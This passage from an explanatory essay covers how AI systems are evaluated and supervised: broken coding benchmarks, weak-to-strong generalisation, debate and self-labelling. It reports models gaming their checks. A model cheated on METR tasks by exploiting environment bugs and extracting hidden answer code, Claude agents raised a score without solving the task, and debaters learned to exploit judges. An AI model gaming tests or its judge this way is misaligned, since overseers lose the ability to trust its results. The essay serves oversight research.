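Even with a complete set of Lean proofs, people would still have to judge which results matter and who deserves credit for them. Buzzard doubted whether 23 of his 30 manuscripts were relevant. Lean's kernel can't check that, because it tests only whether a proof is valid. After the ten results in August, the mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio complained to Scientific American that OpenAI's publicity had made one problem look as if people were stuck on it, although two recent papers had made important progress.

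### Training on tests

Programmers check software by running tests, which are small programs that call the code and compare its output with what it should be. Tests can also train a model. The training program gives a language model a coding problem, has it write several solutions, and runs the tests on each. In one common method, a solution that passes scores 1, a solution that fails scores 0, and the size of the correction is

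correction = score − average score of all attempts

If two of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The program then makes each passing attempt more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and each failing attempt less likely, with a weight of 0.25. Nobody has to supply a correct solution. But if all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing, so the problems can't be far beyond what it can already do.

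The model learns to produce whatever passes the tests, so faulty tests can make it learn the wrong thing. Suppose all eight solutions are correct, but the tests require a function name that the problem never mentions, and only two solutions use it by chance. Training will then reward those two and discourage the other six.

Such tests are common, even in sets that experts have checked. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real software projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair. Hidden tests check that the fault is gone and everything else still works. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidates.

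OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on a second look at 138 of the problems. At least six engineers examined each one, and they found serious faults in the tests or problem descriptions of 59.4%. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One problem required a program to read Python's type hints, and its tests failed any solution without a function called "get_annotation", a name not given in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. For instance, one repair had fixed three faults and the tests checked all three, but the description mentioned only one.

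OpenAI chose these 138 problems because its o3 model often failed them, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole set. Still, at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, were faulty. If nobody could pass those 82 honestly, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

A high score on such a set can reflect memorization rather than skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from the project's release notes. All the models that OpenAI probed could reproduce details of some problems or their original fixes, which must have been in their training data.

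OpenAI then recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the set's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks for closer study. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the set is broken. Neither group studied the other 445 tasks as closely, so more of them may be broken.

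Some of these tests were too lenient. The engineers found that low coverage, which lets an incomplete repair pass, was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents put the figure at 4.1%. Lenient tests may be the more dangerous kind for training, because nobody investigates a repair that passes.

The best score on the public tasks was 80.3%. If no model could pass a broken task, the maximum would be between 66% and 73%, so the leading model must have passed a good number of them. Lenient tests probably explain some of these passes, and copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the set after finding that models took solutions from the projects' histories.

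The tests checked answers without human judgment, but OpenAI needed several rounds of human labelling to find out which tests were reliable. The labelling was much less work than grading every solution by hand, but it came only after developers had been quoting the scores for a year and a half.

### When a model satisfies the scorer

A model trained on an automatic score learns whatever raises the score. Doing the task is usually the easiest way, but sometimes exploiting a weakness in the scorer is easier. Training rewards both equally because the scorer does not distinguish between them.

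The effect on measurement can be very large. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that it completes half the time. It measures the length by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

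| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | |

The rule for counting cheating can greatly change a model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate is 50%. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 3 out of 10 if cheating counts as failure, 3 out of 6 if the cheated attempts are left out, and 7 out of 10 if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon is therefore below, at or above the length of these tasks, depending on the rule.

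None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval in the second row extends to more than five years of full-time work. All three rules also count cheating as success if METR failed to notice it.

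METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It used other test results from OpenAI and the general trend to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals. The scoring was automatic, but the result depended on people reading what the model had done and deciding what was fair.

### Answers that contradict each other

When no rule, proof or test can settle a question, a program can still check whether a model's answers are consistent. If two answers contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody knows the right answer. Fluri and colleagues found contradictions in a chess engine and an AI judge. They also asked GPT-4 to forecast sports records for a series of future years. A record can only stay the same or improve, but some of GPT-4's forecasts got better and then worse.

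Probabilities have to obey rules too. Suppose a forecaster gives event A a 60% chance, gives B a 50% chance if A happens, and gives both together a 40% chance. The first two figures imply

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A) = 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%

so at least one of the three is wrong. If the forecaster is willing to bet at these odds, a stranger who knows nothing about A or B can take their money. The stranger sells the forecaster a ticket that pays $1 if both happen, for 40 cents. They buy a ticket that pays $1 if B happens, for 50 cents, with a refund if A doesn't happen. They also buy half a ticket on A, for 30 cents. In cents, the stranger's gains and losses are:

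| Bet | Both happen | Only A happens | A does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell "A and B" | −60 | +40 | +40 |
| Buy "B if A" | +50 | −50 | 0 |
| Buy half of "A" | +20 | +20 | −30 |
| Total | +10 | +10 | +10 |

The stranger makes 10 cents whatever happens, the same as the gap between 40% and 30%.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) turns this idea into a score. It treats the model's probabilities as the prices of an automatic bookmaker, which adjusts its prices as people bet, and calculates the largest profit that someone could guarantee. For an event with probability a and its opposite with probability b, this works out as

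profit = −2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)]

If a and b add up to 100%, the profit is zero. If they are 60% and 50%, the profit is about 1 cent for a bookmaker of the size the paper uses, which is just enough to fail the check's 1-cent limit. The score is stricter near certainty. If a and b are 99% and 11%, which also add up to 110%, the profit is nearly 6 cents.

Later events will provide a better test of forecasts, as they did for hurricanes, but a consistency check is useful in the meantime, particularly for questions that won't be settled for years. For a bail decision, such a check may be one of the few available, since nobody learns what a defendant kept in jail would have done if released.

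A failed check doesn't show which answer to change. Suppose the right figures in the first example were 80%, 50% and 40%, so that only the forecaster's 60% was wrong. The forecaster could remove the contradiction by lowering the 40% to 30%. The three probabilities would then agree, so no one could profit from them without knowing something about A or B, but two of them would be wrong instead of one.

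## Experiments in which weaker judges supervise stronger models

Some questions cannot be settled by a measurement, a later outcome or an automatic check. If a model writes a million lines of code, a test suite can show whether the program runs, but someone still has to judge whether it does what its user intended and is safe to use. That person may understand the code much less well than the model.

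Researchers cannot study this problem directly, because without the right answers they could not tell whether the supervision had worked. Instead, they choose a task whose answers they know and hide those answers from a weak supervisor (a person or model less capable than the model it trains or judges). They then use the answers to measure how much of its ability the stronger model showed under that supervision.

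### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind at OpenAI, with a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, which showed how well it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure of success was

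gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 72% and the ceiling is 80%, then the gap recovered is 12/20, or 0.6. A score of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the supervisor's mistakes did not lower the student's accuracy.

All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing as training the smallest. Burns and colleagues tested them on three kinds of task: 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics and common sense, chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best move, and reward modelling, in which the model predicted which of two ChatGPT replies a person preferred. Developers use reward models to score an assistant's replies during training, so reward modelling is the closest of the three to supervising a real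 assistant.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | Best improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding confidence: from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 across the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, above 0.4 across some small gaps | Training models of intermediate size in turn, which helped the largest students most |
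| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the replies without their ratings: a gain of 0.1 to 0.2 |

No single improvement worked on every task. Plain training did so poorly on reward modelling that Burns and colleagues concluded that today's methods of training on human ratings will probably work badly for models far more capable than people.

A student model can become more accurate than its only teacher. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student that is right 60% of the time, learns from a teacher that is right 70% of the time, and ends up at 75%. The paper examines complementary knowledge as a possible explanation, meaning that the two models know different things. A large model has already learned from ordinary text what a favourable film review looks like, so it uses the labels mainly to learn which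 of the things it knows it should report. The student may ignore the teacher's mistakes if they follow no pattern it can pick up, but it can learn a consistent mistake, such as labelling every sarcastic review as favourable.

Burns and colleagues found that students did learn their supervisors' mistakes. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had gone through the training data once. On the language datasets, stopping at the best point would have recovered another 15% of the performance gap, but finding that point requires the correct labels. The confidence method reduced the copying by adding a term to the training score that rewards the student for confidence in its own prediction, even when the supervisor's label contradicts it.

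Larger student models copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn those mistakes. This is encouraging, but the reason is still unclear.

### Newer results with weak labels

The gap between the models still matters. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a new method gave larger gains when teacher and student both had 7 billion parameters than when the teacher had only 1.5 billion. People supervising a model far more capable than themselves would be more like the smaller teacher.

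In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. These agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the task was to predict which chat reply people preferred. Two of the human researchers had first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. After five more days, the agents recovered 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* puts the cost at about $18,000.

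The agents could not see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked. Each submission was scored by the gap recovered, so the correct labels still guided the whole search. The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In mathematics, for instance, the most common answer to a question was usually right, so they could score well by choosing it, without using the teacher or the student's own knowledge.

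The agents' best idea also worked on separate mathematics and coding datasets, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. The researchers then took an idea that had recovered 0.78 of the gap and tested it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they did not draw out enough of what the larger model knew. It is also possible that the agents had mostly found tricks suited to two small models and one dataset.

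### Debate before a judge who has not read the text

A weak supervisor may do better with help. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed having two equally capable models argue for opposing answers while a weaker judge chooses between them. They assumed that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they were not allowed to read. Two copies of a model that could read the story debated for three rounds, each defending one of two answers in arguments of at most 150 words. They could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. The paper compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questioned a single adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time.

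| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Language models that could read the story themselves were right 92.5% of the time. By Burns and colleagues' measure, debate therefore recovered about 60% of the gap for model judges. Human judges were also fairly good at telling when they were right. When Khan and colleagues kept only verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy was 94%.

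More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, whereas more persuasive lone advisers made them less accurate. The result for advisers follows from simple arithmetic. If an adviser convinces the judge of a right answer with probability c and of a wrong one with probability w, then

judge's accuracy = ½c + ½(1 − w)

Suppose there are two possible answers, and an adviser argues for the right one half the time and the wrong one half the time. If the adviser convinces the judge in 90% of the first cases (c) and 40% of the second (w), the judge is right 75% of the time. If the adviser always convinces the judge, the judge is right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. In a debate, the side arguing for the wrong answer faces an equally persuasive opponent, and Khan and colleagues found that extra skill helped the honest side more.

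The judges differed from the debaters mainly in not having read the story. Quotations may not help a supervisor who has all the facts but cannot follow the reasoning. Khan and colleagues warn that, without verified quotations, the dishonest side could invent a whole plot in which its answer was correct.

### Debate without a hidden text

Results have been much more mixed when the debaters have no hidden text to quote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on coding and logic tasks whose answers a program could check. Debate beat a single adviser in three of five pairings. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the other two pairings, the judges checked far less once a critic had spoken. One independent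 critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had the two advisers work through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. With the weakest judges, this method did 6.3% better than debate on average, but with two stronger judges it did slightly worse. A judge may need to be fairly capable to learn anything from a debate between advisers.

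*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test with people. Its five experiments collected 507 human judgements about little-known science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. About half the judges started with a false belief about the subject, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

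The gain from debate was statistically significant, but 57.6% accuracy is poor when there are only two possible answers. The percentages fit 53 correct answers from 92 people, and 92 random guesses would produce at least that many about one time in eleven. The judges in the debate also had more mistakes to correct than those with an adviser, because they started ten points lower. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy went from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their significance test does not support this (p = 1.0). The best result came from weighted votes among several people, where accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

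Debate did not reliably help language models judge. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Both models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had less room to improve than the human judges.

Other researchers have begun to use debate to train models. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which models trained through debate were less likely to exploit flaws in their scoring than models trained on an AI judge's ratings. In another experiment, debate training improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

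### Persuasion by models and the human judge

A model trained to win over a judge learns whatever convinces the judge, and models have become very good at convincing people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied nearly 19,000 text conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In their main experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a person or an AI system. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

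The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they gave. They wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. Listeners were also very bad at noticing falsehoods, as the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's feeling that the partner had lied or made things up.

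These results count against supervising a model by asking it to explain itself. They are less relevant to debate, because nobody challenged the AI's claims. Policy questions also have no agreed right answer, so the study did not measure how often people reached a wrong one. It still supports two rules that Khan and colleagues used, limiting the length of arguments and having a program check quotations, because judges who cannot tell true claims from false ones need another way to check them.

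The AI's persuasive effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again, typically ten months later. This decline would not help much with supervision, because a model can learn from a judge's verdict before the judge reconsiders.

### Labels that a model finds consistent

Another approach is to leave out the supervisor and have the model label its own training data. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did this with a method they call Internal Coherence Maximization. It looks for a set of labels in which each one is easy for the model to predict from the others and no two contradict each other. The score is

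α × Σ log P(label, given all the other labels) − number of contradictions

where α sets how much the first part counts. Suppose there are four statements about which kinds of behaviour are harmless. If the labels all follow the model's idea of harmlessness, it might give each one a probability of 90% after seeing the other three, and the sum is 4 × ln 0.9, or −0.42. If the labels follow no idea at all, each might get 50%, and the sum is −2.77. Labelling every statement "true" would also be easy to predict, so the second part of the score penalises contradictions, such as accepting both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A".

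The program starts with about eight examples that it labels at random. It then adds or revises one label at a time, repairs any contradictions, and keeps changes that improve the score. Early on it also accepts some changes that don't improve the score, to avoid getting stuck with a poor set of labels. Finally, the model trains on the finished labels.

| Task | Accuracy with labels from outside | Accuracy with the model's own labels |
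|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this claim true or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| Which of two replies is better? | 65.5% | 68.0% |

The outside labels were the correct answers in the first three tasks and one person's opinion of each pair in the last. On the blog task, five annotators were right on only 60% of a sample of 100 pairs, judged against what the bloggers had said about themselves. The model did much better than the annotators did, without anyone giving it a correct label.

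Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which the method was bound to fail. In each pair of poems, they counted the one that mentioned the sun as better, but they told the model only to judge which poem was better. It did no better than chance, because mentioning the sun was not among the criteria it used to judge poems. The method can only bring out concepts that the model already has and would apply without being told to.

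Even then, the model may settle on the wrong concept. Labels based on how confident a text sounds could be just as consistent as labels based on whether it is true. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) built datasets with prominent features of this kind, and all the methods it studied did worse on them. Unequal numbers of true and false examples sometimes caused problems too, and the methods were often overconfident on questions of value. The paper concludes that earlier tests may have overstated how well the methods work because their datasets were unusually tidy.

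### From known answers to unknown ones

All these experiments need known answers for scoring, but the methods are meant for tasks where the answers aren't known. Whether success in the experiments predicts success on those tasks depends on how similar the two kinds of task are.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may not hold for future models supervised by people. First, their large models had probably seen people discuss many of the test subjects online, so they already had the knowledge that training brought out. An ability beyond anything people have written down may be harder to bring out. Second, future models may be very good at predicting what a person would say. A model trained on people's judgements could then learn to give the answer they expect, even when it could work out a better one. The small supervisors in the experiment were perhaps harder to imitate,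 because the large models had never trained on text the small ones had written.

The correct answers also helped researchers choose their methods. Burns and colleagues checked their results against the correct answers many times while developing the experiment, although they held out their largest model and about half the language datasets. Claude's agents received a score after every submission. On a task nobody can score, researchers would have to pick a method that had worked elsewhere. The failed transfer to Claude Sonnet 4 shows that this can fail even between two datasets of chat replies.

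They might also fail to notice when it had gone wrong. Suppose a supervisor answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 700 right. One student differs from the supervisor on 155 questions, 120 that the supervisor got wrong and 35 that it got right, so this student gets 785 right. Another student also differs on 155 questions, but the supervisor was right on all of them, so this student gets only 545 right. Someone without the correct answers would see only that each student disagrees with the supervisor 15.5% of the time.

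The blog task is better evidence than most, because people do it badly and the answers did not come from anyone's judgement of the posts. Researchers could run more tests like it, for example by having weak supervisors train a model to forecast events and then waiting for the outcomes. This would show whether a method works when the answers do not yet exist, although it would not cover questions that never get an answer.

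The experiments so far show that a strong model that already understands a task can often do it better than its supervisor. They give much less reason to trust any particular answer that nobody can check.

### Whether people have to define the task

Makrehchi (2025), in *Reverse Supervision at Scale*, argues that computing power can never remove the need for human input. Someone has to state the objective, define the categories and supply at least a small set of labelled examples, or input of similar quality. His formal argument concerns a program with a few trusted labels and a large pool of unlabelled examples. It tries every possible labelling of the pool, trains a model on each, and keeps the one that does best on the trusted labels. With two categories and n examples, the number of labellings is

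2ⁿ

For 100 examples this is about 10³⁰. A computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more examples in the same time, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. The best-known quantum search method would only halve the exponent.

The calculation is right, but it only rules out blind search. Wen, Ankner and colleagues found good labels for 2,560 examples by trying far fewer than 2²⁵⁶⁰ combinations, because their program used the model's existing knowledge to guide the search. Makrehchi accepts that such knowledge makes the search manageable, so his proof does not show that people must supply labels for each new task.

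He also argues, without proving it, that labels express what people want. The sun poems support this. The researchers chose their rule arbitrarily, so no amount of computing would have revealed it, but a few labelled pairs or one sentence would have conveyed it. Similarly, an older method of finding truth inside a language model can divide statements into two consistent groups but cannot tell which group is true, so Wen and colleagues scored it both ways and reported the better result.

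People have to say what the task is, but they may not need to label examples of it. In the mathematics test, the words "I think this claim is true" and the rule that two different answers cannot both be right were enough, because the model had already trained on a huge amount of human writing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) calls the whole process "semi-supervised" because the last step of training uses no labels but earlier steps do.

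GraphCast's developers also set a goal without labelling anything, by choosing how much each weather quantity should count. A goal may be harder to get right than a label because a poorly chosen goal affects every answer.

### Human judgement in current AI development

Wen, Ankner and colleagues also compared their method with human labels that Anthropic uses in production. They built 5,000 pairs of replies, had Claude Sonnet 4's underlying model label them, and trained a reward model on those labels. They used this reward model to train one assistant, and a reward model based on the human labels to train another. The two assistants scored about the same on average, though the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The researchers suspect that the human labels were better in those last two subjects, where right and wrong are clearer.

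The final scores in this comparison came from another of Anthropic's reward models rather than from people or independent checks, which is a weakness. If that model overlooks some of the same errors as the assistants, the scores will not reflect those errors.

People still do much of the checking behind such experiments. In the test of chat replies, four people decided the correct answers by majority vote, so even this paper would count as using human labels under the rules of the 2020 bet. In the experiment with Claude's agents, researchers worked hard to remove shortcuts from the datasets. For example, they balanced right and wrong programs at every level of difficulty so that a model could not guess from difficulty alone. The agents still found other shortcuts. Now that agents can propose and try out ideas cheaply, Wen, Qiu and colleagues expect the design of good tests to become the main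 limit on this kind of research.

Developers who used self-labelling to train an assistant on written principles would also need people to write the principles and check that the model interprets them as intended. When the model is more capable than its checkers, that check is itself weak supervision. Wen, Ankner and colleagues suggest that other models could help people check by writing critiques.
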